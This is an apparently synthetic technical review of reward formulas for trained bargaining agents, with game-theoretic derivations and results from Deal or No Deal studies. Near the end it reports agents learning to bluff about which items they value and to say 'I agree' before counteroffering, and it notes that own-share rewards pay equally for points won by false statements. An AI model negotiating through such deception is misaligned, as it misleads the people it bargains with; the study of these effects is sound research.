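# Reward designs for trained bargaining agents: own share, winning margin, joint surplus and fairness

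## How a bargaining agent is trained and what is measured

In automated negotiation, software settles a price or divides goods with another party, who may be a person or another program. Programmers long wrote the bargaining rules by hand, but since about 2017 researchers have also trained neural networks to bargain through reinforcement learning. The program, called an agent, plays a bargaining game thousands or millions of times. A formula turns each outcome into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that moves that led to high numbers become more frequent. Researchers choose the formula, which can measure the agent's own gain alone, its lead over the other side, the two sides' combined gain, or how evenly the two came out.

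### Deal or No Deal

Much of the research uses a game that *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Facebook AI Research, introduced. Two players see the same pool of five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and must divide it. Each player has private point values for the objects. The whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player, every object is worth something to at least one of them, and some objects are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. The players take turns writing messages. When one declares a deal, each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score zero. They may also give up after ten turns, and again both score zero. The no-deal payoff, the score each player gets without an agreement, is therefore zero.

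Later versions change the rules. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the conversation with alternating formal proposals, at most five per player. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, draw the deadline at random between four and ten turns. They had tried a fixed limit of ten, but a player who knows when the game ends can stall and then make a lopsided last offer, which the other must take or get nothing. In the language-model version of *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a deal closes only when one player formally accepts the other's formal proposal, and writing "I agree" in ordinary text has no effect. A failed deal, scored as zero, can therefore result from a formatting error as well as from hard bargaining.

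In one sample dialogue from Lewis and colleagues, the pool is three books, three hats and one ball. To player A, a hat is worth 2 points and a book or a ball 1. To player B, a book is worth 2 and a hat or a ball 1. Suppose they split the pool roughly by count, so that A takes two books, one hat and the ball (5 points) and B takes one book and two hats (4 points). If A then trades a book for a hat, each player gives up 1 point and receives 2. After a second such swap, A holds all the hats and the ball, worth 7, and B holds all the books, worth 6. The total has risen from 9 to 13, although the objects are the same. The surplus is this total gain over no deal, and it grows whenever an object moves to the player who values it more.

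Unlike the 5–4 deal, the 7–6 deal is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other division makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Pareto-optimality is a weak standard, because eight of this pool's 32 possible divisions meet it, including one that gives A 9 points and B 2, and one that gives A everything. The players therefore have to find swaps that help them both while competing, in the same conversation, over who gets the ball and how many books A keeps.

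### From score to behaviour

An agent's policy assigns a probability to every possible next move, given the agent's own values and the conversation so far. During training, the agent repeatedly plays the game by sampling moves from its policy. After each game ends, with or without a deal, the formula computes a reward and the algorithm uses it to adjust the probabilities.

If the agent plays the same scenario four times and scores 9, 7, 4 and 0, its average is 5. The algorithm then makes the moves from the 9-point and 7-point games more likely and those from the other two less likely, with larger changes for scores further from the average. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, train language models of 4 and 9 billion parameters this way, subtracting the group's average reward from each game's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Lewis and colleagues,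 working with small recurrent networks, compared each game's reward with a running average of past rewards and gave more weight to moves near the end. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a simpler method on GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind current models. They had the model play 500 games, discarded every dialogue that did not score above the average, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds.

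This is a fairly crude way to assign credit. In a 9-point game, training reinforces a pointless remark along with the offer that won the points, and this noise averages out only over many games. If all four games end without a deal, every score equals the average, so the algorithm learns nothing from them.

The agent also learns from and adapts to its opponent. Lewis and colleagues trained their agent against a frozen model that imitated human negotiators, and Liao and colleagues trained theirs against a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues trained two separate models against each other, each on its own reward.

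### Payoff and training reward

A party's payoff is what it actually gains from the outcome, in points or money. The training reward is the number the learning algorithm maximises. The two can coincide, and then the agent has an own-share reward. They can also differ for dull reasons (Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty for invalid moves) or because the designer wants a different kind of negotiator. Liao and colleagues put the main options on one line:

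training reward = own payoff + λ × other side's payoff

The partner weight λ runs from −1 to 1. With λ = 0 the agent has the own-share reward. With λ = 1 both agents receive the sum of the payoffs, which is a joint-surplus reward. With λ = −1 the agent has a margin reward, its own payoff minus the other side's, and the game becomes zero-sum, so any reward one agent gains, the other loses. Cao and colleagues had earlier expressed the same idea with a separate weight on each side's payoff. They called an agent selfish when the weight on the other side's payoff is zero and prosocial when both weights are one.

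For player A in the example, the rewards come out as follows.

| Outcome (A's payoff – B's payoff) | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by count, 5–4 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| After the swaps, 7–6 | 7 | 13 | 1 |
| A also keeps two books, 9–2 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| No deal, 0–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The objects and the players' gains are the same in every column, but the rewards rank the deals differently. The joint-surplus reward ranks 7–6 above 9–2, while the own-share and margin rewards favour 9–2. The margin reward also gives 5–4 and 7–6 the same score, because the two extra points on each side cancel. The scales differ too, and Liao and colleagues give the highest possible reward in a game as 10 for λ = 0 and λ = −1, and as 19 for λ = 1. Comparing agents from different columns by their training reward would therefore be meaningless, so they have to be compared by their payoffs.

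Some designs do not fit on the line. A win reward depends only on whether the agent ends with more than the other side, not on the margin. An inequity-averse reward, based on the work of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, subtracts one penalty from the agent's own payoff if the agent ends behind and another if it ends ahead. A fixed λ cannot reproduce these penalties because it gives the other side's points the same weight whether that side is ahead or behind.

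### Opening demand, concession speed, breakdown rate and exploitability

The opening demand is the share an agent asks for in its first offer. An evaluator finds the first division the agent proposes in the transcript and adds up what the agent's share would be worth to it. In the sample dialogue, A (the trained agent) first claims all the books and hats, which are worth 9 points out of 10 to A. B, a human, opens with the same claim, which is also worth 9 to B. When the bargaining is over a price, there is no pool to share, so Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, measure how far the first offer is from the midpoint of the bargaining zone, the range between the lowest price the seller can take and the highest the buyer can pay.

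Concession speed is how fast the demands fall after that. A goes from 9 to 8 and then accepts 7, an average of 1 point per step. B goes from 9 to 7 to 6, or 1.5 per step. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, compute the same thing for a seller's price:

concession slope = (1/T) × Σ (price in round t−1 − price in round t), summed over the T rounds

The sum reduces to the first price minus the last, so the slope doesn't reflect when the concessions were made. A seller who holds firm for nine rounds and concedes in the tenth gets the same figure as one who moves steadily between the same two prices. Older models of bargaining capture timing by making the concession grow as elapsed time raised to some power. With a power below 1, most of the movement comes early (a "conceder"), and with a power above 1 it comes late ("boulware"). Shah and colleagues replace this with an S-shaped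 curve, because a single power cannot describe a negotiator who is rigid, then flexible, then rigid again. They use the curve to derive a rigidity index, which is roughly the fraction of the negotiation outside the stretch of fastest movement.

All of this requires a clean list of offers, which free conversation does not provide. Luca and colleagues use a second language model to extract the seller's price from each message, and they carry the previous price forward when a message contains none. As a result, a seller who changes the subject appears to be holding firm on price.

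The breakdown rate is the fraction of negotiations that end without a deal although some deal would have benefited both sides. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts feasible and infeasible negotiations separately, because walking away is correct when the buyer's limit lies below the seller's. Luca and colleagues give the buyer a budget below the seller's cost in half of their conditions, so agents that respect their limits and reach every feasible deal would have a raw deal rate of 50%. In Deal or No Deal, the rules on item values guarantee that some division gives both players points, so every failure to agree counts as a breakdown. Breakdowns cannot occur in some environments, such as the item-splitting game in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), where a fixed rule turns the two proposals into a division whether or not the players agree.

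The average payoff is also hard to interpret without the breakdown rate. For a game where failing to agree pays zero, Zhang and colleagues write the average payoff as the probability of a deal times the average payoff when there is one. An agent that reaches a deal in nine games out of ten and earns 6 points per deal averages 5.4 points, as does one that reaches a deal in six out of ten and earns 9. Wang and colleagues report an agent's payoff over agreed deals only, so a reader has to multiply it by the agreement rate to get the average over all games.

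Exploitability is how much an agent loses to an opponent that takes advantage of its behaviour. It can't be read from ordinary transcripts, so the evaluator has to build the opponent. In the procedure described in *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), the evaluator freezes the agent, treats it as part of the environment, and trains a new agent against it. A textbook treatment, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the same procedure and reports the exploiter's success rate once its training has converged. Since the exploiter is rarely the best possible one, the result is only a lower bound, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) points out. A high figure therefore proves a weakness, but a low one may just mean that the exploiter trained badly.

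The definition of exploitability also has to be adjusted for bargaining. Timbers and colleagues work with zero-sum games, where exploitability is the value of the game under best play minus what the agent gets against its worst-case opponent. In Deal or No Deal, the worst-case opponent refuses every deal, so every agent scores zero and the measure can't distinguish between them. The useful exploiter maximises its own payoff. Even then, the exploiter's gain and the victim's loss need to be reported separately. If A exploits a pliable B and moves the deal from 7–6 to 9–2, A gains 2 points while B loses 4. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) scores exploiters by the victim's loss and notes that this matches the exploiter's gain only when the game is zero-sum.

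### Self-play and cross-play

An agent plays against copies of itself in self-play and against separately trained agents in cross-play, though usage varies. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) counts any two policies trained jointly as self-play, while Wang and colleagues use "cross-play" for a match between their two jointly trained models. Self-play is convenient and takes few resources, but it is a poor test of a negotiator.

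Under a margin reward, the two agents' rewards always sum to zero, so as Liao and colleagues remark, the average self-play score is zero however strong the agent is. Under other rewards the score varies, but it can still misrepresent the agent's strength. An agent that opens with a modest demand and accepts any counteroffer settles at 7–6 every time against its copy. It looks excellent because the copy never demands more, and those games don't show that it would also accept a 9–2 split in its opponent's favor. An agent that repeats a 9-point demand until the deadline scores nothing against its copy but may do very well against the first agent.

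Copies of a model also share habits that other players lack. For example, both copies may learn to enter, at the end of the game, the objects the *other* side should receive. Their entries still add up to the whole pool, so the game records a valid deal. With a partner who follows the instructions, the entries conflict and both players score zero. Liao and colleagues describe a model that had learned this convention.

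An agent's score against its training partner can also overstate how well it will do against others, even when that partner is not a copy of the agent. Wang and colleagues define the "static-counterpart mismatch" as the agent's average reward against its training partner minus its average reward against the partners it meets afterwards. The gap is positive when the agent earns its high scores in conversations that only the training partner would be likely to have. Their remedy is to test frozen agents against held-out counterparts that share no parameters, prompts or reward logic with the training system.

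Cross-play is better evidence, but a single cross-play score still depends on both the agent's skill and the opponent's. Zhang and colleagues object to model-against-model testing for this reason. They instead use a simulated counterpart whose price limit, urgency and bargaining style the evaluator knows exactly, so the evaluator can tell whose mistake lost a deal. But the agent then faces only the kinds of counterpart the designers thought to write.

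## What each reward makes an agent demand and accept

A reward formula and a set of bargaining rules determine how a perfect maximiser would bargain. This gives a baseline for judging trained agents, which are not perfect maximisers. In the games below, each side knows the other's reward unless noted. The calculation starts with the side that answers an offer, because a proposer who knows the other side's acceptance threshold can demand everything above it.

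### A single offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share s of a pie worth 1 and keeps the remaining 1 − s. If the responder refuses, both get zero. A responder with partner weight λ who accepts earns

reward = s + λ(1 − s)

and one who refuses earns 0. Accepting is at least as good when s(1 − λ) ≥ −λ. For any λ below 1 the bracket is positive, so dividing by it gives the threshold:

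accept if s ≥ −λ/(1 − λ)

With the own-share reward (λ = 0), the threshold is zero, and the responder takes any positive share. With the margin reward (λ = −1), it is one half, because a responder who gets less than the proposer has a negative reward, while no deal gives zero. A responder with λ = −0.5 accepts no less than a third. With a positive λ, the threshold is below zero, so the responder would accept a loss to close the deal. At λ = 0.5, it would give up 1 for the proposer to get 2, since −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. Such offers are possible in a price negotiation but not in the ultimatum game.

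The proposer's reward is 1 − s + λs, or 1 − (1 − λ)s. For any partner weight λ below 1, this falls as s rises, so a proposer dividing a fixed total offers the least that the responder will accept. Even at λ = 0.9, each point the proposer gives away subtracts 1 from its reward and adds back only 0.9. The opening demand in this game therefore depends on the responder's λ and hardly at all on the proposer's own.

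At λ = 1, every split gives the same reward of 1. The responder accepts any offer, and the proposer has no reason to prefer one offer to another, so its demands will depend on its behavior before training or on chance during training.

Negative weights on both sides shrink the range of possible deals. If both players have the same negative λ, each needs a share of at least −λ/(1 − λ). At λ = −0.5, that leaves offers between one third and two thirds. At λ = −1, only an even split remains, and both players are indifferent between that and no deal.

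When the pie is not fixed, an agent still accepts a deal if its own payoff plus λ times the other side's is at least zero. In the pool of books, hats and a ball from the sample dialogue, player B's margin reward for the 7–6 deal is −1, so B refuses it and gets 0 points instead of 6. None of the 32 divisions gives the two players equal points, so one player always ends up behind and prefers no deal. Two ideal margin agents would therefore never agree on this pool, although a deal worth 13 points in total is available. With a milder weight of λ = −0.5, B accepts 7–6 (a reward of 6 − 3.5 = 2.5) but refuses 9–2 (2 − 4.5 = −2.5).

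### Penalties for ending behind or ahead

The formula behind the inequity-averse reward dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people maximise

own payoff − α × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

Here α is the envy weight and β is the guilt weight. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. Someone who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other side. At β = 1, that person would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They put no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind and has α = 4 will give up one dollar to reduce the other side's payoff by $1.25.

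In the ultimatum game, a responder offered less than half is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting gives s − α(1 − 2s), which is at least zero when

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

The threshold is 0.2 at α = 1/3 and 0.3 at α = 0.75, and it approaches one half as α grows. The responder always accepts half or more. Refusing an offer above half would make the payoffs equal, but both agents would get nothing.

A proposer who offers a share s below half is ahead by 1 − 2s. With guilt weight β, its reward is 1 − s − β(1 − 2s), or (1 − β) − (1 − 2β)s. If β is above 0.5, this rises with s, so the proposer offers half. If β is below 0.5, it falls with s, so the proposer offers only the responder's threshold. A guilt weight of 0.4 therefore produces the same offer as a guilt weight of zero. A designer who raises β gradually should see no change in an ideal proposer's demands until β passes 0.5, when they drop to half.

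The formula can also be read as a partner weight, λ, that changes sign. When the agent is behind, its reward is (1 + α) × own payoff − α × other's payoff, which ranks deals the same way as λ = −α/(1 + α). When it is ahead, the equivalent is λ = β/(1 − β). With α and β both at 0.75, the agent behaves as if λ were about −0.43 while behind and 3 while ahead.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, used the formula as the training reward for small recurrent networks in Deal or No Deal. They listed several pairs of weights and trained agents on two, which they called selfish and fair. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used it for groups of five agents that harvest apples and can fine one another. Their results were strongest with a large α and a very small β. The table shows how agents with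 these settings would behave in the ultimatum game.

| Setting | α | β | Refuses less than | Offers a copy of itself | Offers an own-share agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues, selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chawla and colleagues, dislikes being behind | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Chawla and colleagues, fair | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hughes and colleagues, strongest results | 5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

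In self-play, the fair agent and the agent with α = 5 both reach splits at or near one half. The fair agent offers half even without a threat of refusal, while the agent with α = 5 offers 0.45 only because its copy would refuse anything lower. Against an own-share agent, which accepts any offer, the agent with α = 5 offers nothing.

If the proposer doesn't know the responder's α, negotiations can fail even when both sides play optimally. Suppose an own-share proposer meets responders with α = 0.75 a fraction q of the time and own-share responders otherwise. An offer of 0.3 always succeeds and leaves the proposer 0.7. An offer just above zero succeeds only with the own-share responders, so it earns about 1 − q on average. The low offer is better for the proposer whenever q is below 0.3, and the breakdown rate is then q, which can be almost 30%.

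Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why people don't behave like own-share maximisers, who would offer nothing and accept anything. In the ultimatum experiments they collected, 71% of offers gave the responder 40% to 50% of the pie, and under 4% of offers gave less than 20%. People often refused low offers, even in an Indonesian experiment where the stake equalled three months' income.

Their model also predicts when a dislike of inequality stops mattering. When several proposers compete for one responder, the responder gets the entire pie, whatever the players' α and β. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result by offering less, so each does better by outbidding the others. With one proposer and several competing responders, there is always an equilibrium in which the responders accept an offer of zero, provided the proposer's guilt weight isn't very high. In a five-round experiment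 with competing responders, the average acceptance threshold fell below 5% of the pie. An inequity-averse reward can therefore make an agent negotiate firmly in a two-party deal but have no effect on the price when it is one of ten sellers.

### One price for a buyer whose value is unknown

In the ultimatum game with known rewards, ideal players fail to reach a deal only when negative weights leave no deal that both would accept. In most real negotiations, a seller also has to guess what the buyer would pay, so a higher price raises the risk of no sale. In the simplest version, a seller with zero cost names one price p. The buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the buyer knows it. A buyer who maximises its own payoff buys if the value is at least p.

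The chance of no sale is then p. Since every sale would benefit both sides at some price, p is also the breakdown rate. The seller's average payoff is p(1 − p). The buyer gains (1 − p)/2 on average when it buys, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its average payoff is (1 − p)²/2. For a seller with partner weight λ,

average reward = p(1 − p) + λ(1 − p)²/2

The slope with respect to p is 1 − 2p − λ(1 − p). Setting it to zero gives the best price:

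p = (1 − λ)/(2 − λ)

| Seller's λ | Price = chance of no sale | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (margin) | 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.278 |
| 0 (own share) | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 1 (joint surplus) | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The own-share seller loses half of all possible sales because a lower price would sell more often but earn less. The margin seller loses two thirds. Compared with the own-share seller, it earns 0.028 less but leaves the buyer with 0.069 less, so its lead over the buyer grows from 0.125 to 0.167.

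The margin seller earns exactly as much as the seller with λ = 0.5, because their prices are equally far from the most profitable one, but its buyers get only a quarter as much. Moderate generosity reduces the seller's earnings only slightly near that price. Moving from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 lowers them by 0.028 and raises the buyer's gain by 0.097. Moving from there to λ = 1 reduces the seller's earnings to zero and raises the combined gain of seller and buyer by only 0.056.

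Any λ below 1 leaves some sales unmade in this game. Economists have found the same tendency in more general settings. *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, a theoretical paper, found that altruistic agents trade more often than selfish ones when both have private information. Rivero Wildemauwe (2023), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, found that some worthwhile trades fail even when the agents are substantially altruistic.

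Rivero Wildemauwe mainly studies a reward that mixes the agent's own payoff with the payoff it would get if the other side used the agent's strategy. Chance decides who buys and who sells. No weight on the partner's payoff can reproduce this reward. If every trade is worthwhile, even a tiny weight on the second payoff removes the equilibria with lost sales, because a seller with this reward has an incentive to name a price that it would accept as a buyer. The result holds for a game in which the buyer sets its highest acceptable price at the same time as the seller names a price, so it doesn't directly apply to a seller who moves first.

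The table assumes an own-share buyer, but in self-play the buyer has the same λ as the seller. A buyer with partner weight λ buys when its value is at least (1 − λ)p. With that rule, the chance of no sale is 1/(2 + λ) for −1 ≤ λ < 1. Two margin agents never trade, because the buyer refuses any sale that leaves it behind and the seller gains nothing from the rest. Two agents with λ = 0.5 fail to trade 40% of the time, at a price of 0.8. The seller averages 0.48 and the buyer loses 0.06, so the buyer would do better by never trading. It sometimes accepts a price above its value because it gives weight to the seller's payoff. The seller takes advantage of this because it still counts a point of its own twice as much as a point of the buyer's. The sum of their payoffs is 0.42, compared with 0.375 for two own-share agents.

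### A penalty for failing to agree

A designer who only wants fewer breakdowns could leave the other side's payoff out of the reward and subtract a penalty d whenever a negotiation ends without a deal. For the seller with one price and an own-share buyer,

average reward = p(1 − p) − dp

The slope is 1 − 2p − d, so the best price is (1 − d)/2. A penalty of 1/3 lowers the price from 1/2 to 1/3, as does a partner weight of 0.5. In this game, every partner weight λ has an equivalent penalty d = λ/(2 − λ). The margin reward's equivalent penalty is −1/3, which is a bonus for walking away.

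The penalty is simpler because it requires only the agent's own payoff and a record of whether the parties agreed. A partner weight also requires the other side's payoff, which a simulator can supply but a human customer usually won't.

The no-deal penalty d and the partner weight λ have different effects when no worthwhile deal exists. If the seller's cost is 0.8 instead of zero, then with d = 1/3 the best price is (1 + 0.8 − 1/3)/2, or about 0.73, and the seller loses 0.07 on every sale. Some buyers at that price value the object at less than it costs to supply, so selling to them reduces the joint surplus. With λ = 0.5 the best price is (1 + 0.8 − 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.87, which is still above cost. An agent with a partner weight between 0 and 1 accepts a loss only if the other side gains more than the agent loses. An agent with a no-deal penalty accepts any loss smaller than d, whatever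 the other side gains. Zhang and colleagues' separation of feasible from infeasible negotiations suggests applying the penalty only when a mutually beneficial deal existed. The trainer would then have to know both sides' limits, which makes the penalty much less simple to use.

The penalty is safer against an opponent that makes extreme demands. An agent with d = 1/3 gives up at most 1/3 to get a deal, while an agent with λ = 0.5 will give up as much as 1 when dividing a pie of 1, even though both charge the same price in the zero-cost game.

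### Alternating offers

Most negotiations allow a counteroffer. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1 until one of them accepts, with no last round. The players need a reason to hurry. If each round subtracts a fixed amount from each player's payoff and the first player loses less per round, the first player gets the whole pie. In the more common version, each further round multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so if δ is 0.9, a deal loses a tenth of its value with each refusal. Agents face similar pressure in training when the environment cuts conversations off at random, as in Cao and colleagues' version of Deal or No Deal.

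Let both players have partner weight λ, and let x be the share a player keeps when it proposes. The responder can accept 1 − x now, or refuse and keep x itself one round later. The proposer raises x until the two are equally good:

(1 − x) + λx = δ[x + λ(1 − x)]

Collecting the terms in x gives

x = (1 − δλ)/((1 − λ)(1 + δ))

A share cannot exceed the whole pie, so x stays at 1 once λ reaches δ. For own-share agents the formula reduces to 1/(1 + δ), which is slightly more than half when δ is close to 1. *Inequality aversion causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining* (Kohler and Schlag, 2017) solves the game for players with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences. Setting the guilt weight to λ/(1 + λ) and the envy weight to −λ/(1 + λ) in its solution gives the same formula.

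| λ on both sides | First proposer's share, δ = 0.9 | First proposer's share, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that care more about each other thus reach less equal deals, because caring weakens the responder's threat to refuse. A player's reward from a deal is λ + (1 − λ) × its own share. The first term is the same however they divide the pie, but it shrinks with every round of delay, so a more prosocial responder has more to lose by waiting. A higher λ also shrinks the second term, which is the only part the responder could improve by making the next offer. The responder therefore settles for a smaller share. The proposer cares about the responder too, but as in the ultimatum game, it still prefers a point of its own to a point of the responder's, so it offers only the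 smallest share the responder will accept.

Different weights on the two sides separate these effects. Write k for λ/(1 − λ). As long as the result leaves both players' proposals between 0 and 1, the first proposer's share is

(1 + k of the responder − δ × k of the proposer)/(1 + δ)

The proposer's share rises when the responder gives weight to the proposer's share, and falls by a smaller amount when the proposer gives weight to the responder's, because that weakens a threat the proposer could carry out only a round later. With δ = 0.9, a weight of λ = 0.25 for the responder alone raises the first proposer's share from 53% to 70%, and the same weight for the proposer alone lowers it to 37%. When both agents have this weight, the effects nearly cancel and the share is 54%. A proposer with λ = −0.25 gets 62% against a responder that values only its own share, so a self-interested developer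 might choose a reward for its effect on the opponent's concessions.

Inequity-averse rewards lead to different splits because envy strengthens the responder's threat to reject. Kohler and Schlag found that two players with the same guilt weight β split the pie equally at once if β is above 0.5. Below 0.5, they split it less equally than own-share players only if the envy weight α is smaller than δβ, where δ is the discount factor. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β rules that case out, but a designer can produce it by setting α to zero. With δ = 0.5, α = 0 and β = 0.4, the first proposer keeps 73%, compared with 67% for own-share agents.

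Negative weights on both sides bring the split closer to half, but they also remove the reason to agree quickly. The two rewards add up to 1 + λ, so at λ = −1 delay destroys nothing, and both players get zero from an equal split today, an equal split in a hundred rounds or no deal. Leroch (2015), in *Rubinstein Bargaining with Other-Regarding Preferences*, likewise found that mutually hostile bargainers take longer to agree, but in his analysis their deals are less equal, contrary to the formula here. He also considers bargainers who can harm each other, which this game leaves out. The prediction of delay under negative weights therefore looks safer than the prediction of more equal deals.

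For every other weight in the table, the players in the model agree on the first offer, so the model can't show how fast they concede. Delay appears when players lack information about each other. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2013), in *Relative Concerns and Delays in Bargaining with Private Information*, studied a selfish player and one who dislikes unequal splits, neither of whom knows how impatient the other is. The maximum possible delay falls as the dislike of inequality grows. In their example with the widest uncertainty, where annual discount rates run from 4% to 32%, this maximum falls from 50 days to 32 as the weight on inequality rises from 0.1 to 1. The player who dislikes inequality concedes sooner, and the selfish player has a narrower range of outcomes to hold out for.

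### Learning, language and several issues

These players all know the best move from the start, whereas a trained agent has to find it by trial and error against whatever partner it trains with. Chawla and colleagues point out that about 80% of the human dialogues in Deal or No Deal end in agreement, so a partner that imitates them tends to accept even very bad deals. An own-share agent trained against such a partner learns to make high demands because they succeed, and it meets few of the refusals that would teach it to compromise. The derivations also depend on how ties are resolved. An own-share responder offered nothing gets zero whether it accepts or refuses, so its reward does not favour acceptance. Even human bargainers seem to move towards the equilibrium by trial and error. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected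 the outcome. A model of short-sighted adjustment from one period to the next predicted the direction in which opening proposals moved, but it needed a bias against unequal offers to explain how far they moved.

The inequity-averse reward is also harder to apply when agents are rewarded at different times. Hughes and colleagues note that Fehr and Schmidt's formula applies directly only to games that pay out once. In a longer task, one agent may collect its reward now and another fifty steps later, and a step-by-step comparison would register inequality even if the two rewards are equal. They therefore compare running totals in which older rewards count for less over time. The problem doesn't arise in Deal or No Deal, where both scores arrive together at the end, but it would in a contract with staged payments.

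None of the games includes conversation. In the one-price game, for example, a buyer cannot tell the seller, truthfully or not, that its budget is small, and the seller cannot ask. The price formulas therefore can't predict how much an agent will reveal in a negotiation held in ordinary language, or whether the other side will believe it. In such a negotiation, an own-share agent earns the same reward for points won by a false statement as for points won by a good trade.

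When players bargain over several issues, their combined points depend on the deal. The acceptance tests still apply, but the proposer must find the division that passes them and gives it the highest reward. In the sample pool, suppose player A has an own-share reward and can make only one offer, and player B, who also has an own-share reward, insists on at least one point.

| B's reward | B accepts if it gets | A's best offer (A–B) | Sum |
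|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | at least 1 point | 9–2 | 11 |
| Inequity-averse, α = 0.75 | at least 3/7 of A's points | 8–4 | 12 |
| Margin | at least as many points as A | 6–7 | 13 |

A tougher B gets more points, as in the ultimatum game, but here the sum rises as well, because A has to give up books to satisfy B and each book is worth twice as much to B as to A. A could instead give up the ball as its first concession. It would still keep 9 points, but B would get only 1, for a sum of 10. A's own-share reward is the same for both offers, so it doesn't favour the one that is better for B.

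## Rewarding the agent's own share

An own-share reward is the obvious choice for a developer whose software bargains on a customer's behalf. Agents trained with this reward have reliably learned to demand a lot, as the theory predicts. Whether they also learn to settle seems to depend mostly on which opponents they train against.

### Practice against an agreeable partner

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues in which people played Deal or No Deal, and trained a network to imitate the players. The imitator wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then trained a copy of it against the original, using the copy's own points as the reward. They kept the original frozen because two networks that both kept learning drifted away from human language. To limit this drift further, they followed every four updates for points with one update on the human dialogues. After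 4,086 simulated conversations, they tested the agent against the imitator and against people recruited online. They had told these people that the other player was human.

In another method, called dialogue rollouts, the agent pursues points when it chooses each message. It drafts ten possible messages, simulates five endings of the conversation for each, and sends the message whose endings have the highest average score. The table lists the agent's average points first, counting failed negotiations as zero.

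| Agent | Points against the imitator | Deals | Points against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4–5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7–5.8 | 76.5% |
| Trained on own points | 7.1–4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3–5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitator with rollouts | 7.3–5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2–5.4 | 72.1% |
| Trained on own points, with rollouts | 8.3–4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6–4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitator, training added 1.7 points without causing more deals to fail. Against people, the trained agent did worse than the network it started from, although the paper presents the training as an improvement there too. The trained agent earned slightly more per completed deal, 6.4 points against 6.2, but it lost more than that through failed deals.

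The agent with both training and rollouts outscored its human opponents by 4.6 points to 4.2, but earned slightly less than the plain imitator had. Its deals were worth more to the two sides together than the imitator's (15.1 points against 13.8) and were more often Pareto-optimal (82% against 66%). But it closed so few deals that the average combined score over all games was 8.8 points, down from 10.5 for the imitator.

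The dialogues show why deals were lost. The agents that pursued points tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitator than on people. A made-up example shows why training would favour this. Suppose the agent can settle now for 6 points or keep demanding 9 for up to five more turns, earning nothing if its partner never gives in. If the partner has a 30% chance of giving in on each turn, the demand succeeds about 83% of the time and earns 7.5 points on average. If the chance is 10%, the demand succeeds 41% of the time and earns 3.7. Repeating the demand earns more than settling only when the chance is above about 20%. An agent that only ever practises with the 30% partner learns to repeat itself and has no reason to learn the signs that a partner is about to leave.

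Many people left with zero points rather than give in to an opponent who would not move, much as responders in the ultimatum game refuse low offers. The imitator was trained on human dialogues but rarely reproduced this reaction. The rollouts had the same flaw because they predicted the other side's replies with a network trained on the same dialogues.

The same gap probably caused other habits. The agent with rollouts and training would sometimes begin a message with "deal" or "I agree" and then make a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. In the human transcripts, such words usually come at the end, when the partner has stopped objecting, so Lewis and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to use them to get offers accepted.

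The agents also learned to bluff, a tactic nobody had programmed. In one game the pool was four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth anything to the agent. It first asked for the books and hats, then offered the books as a concession and took both hats, for the full 10 points. Its human partner got 6.

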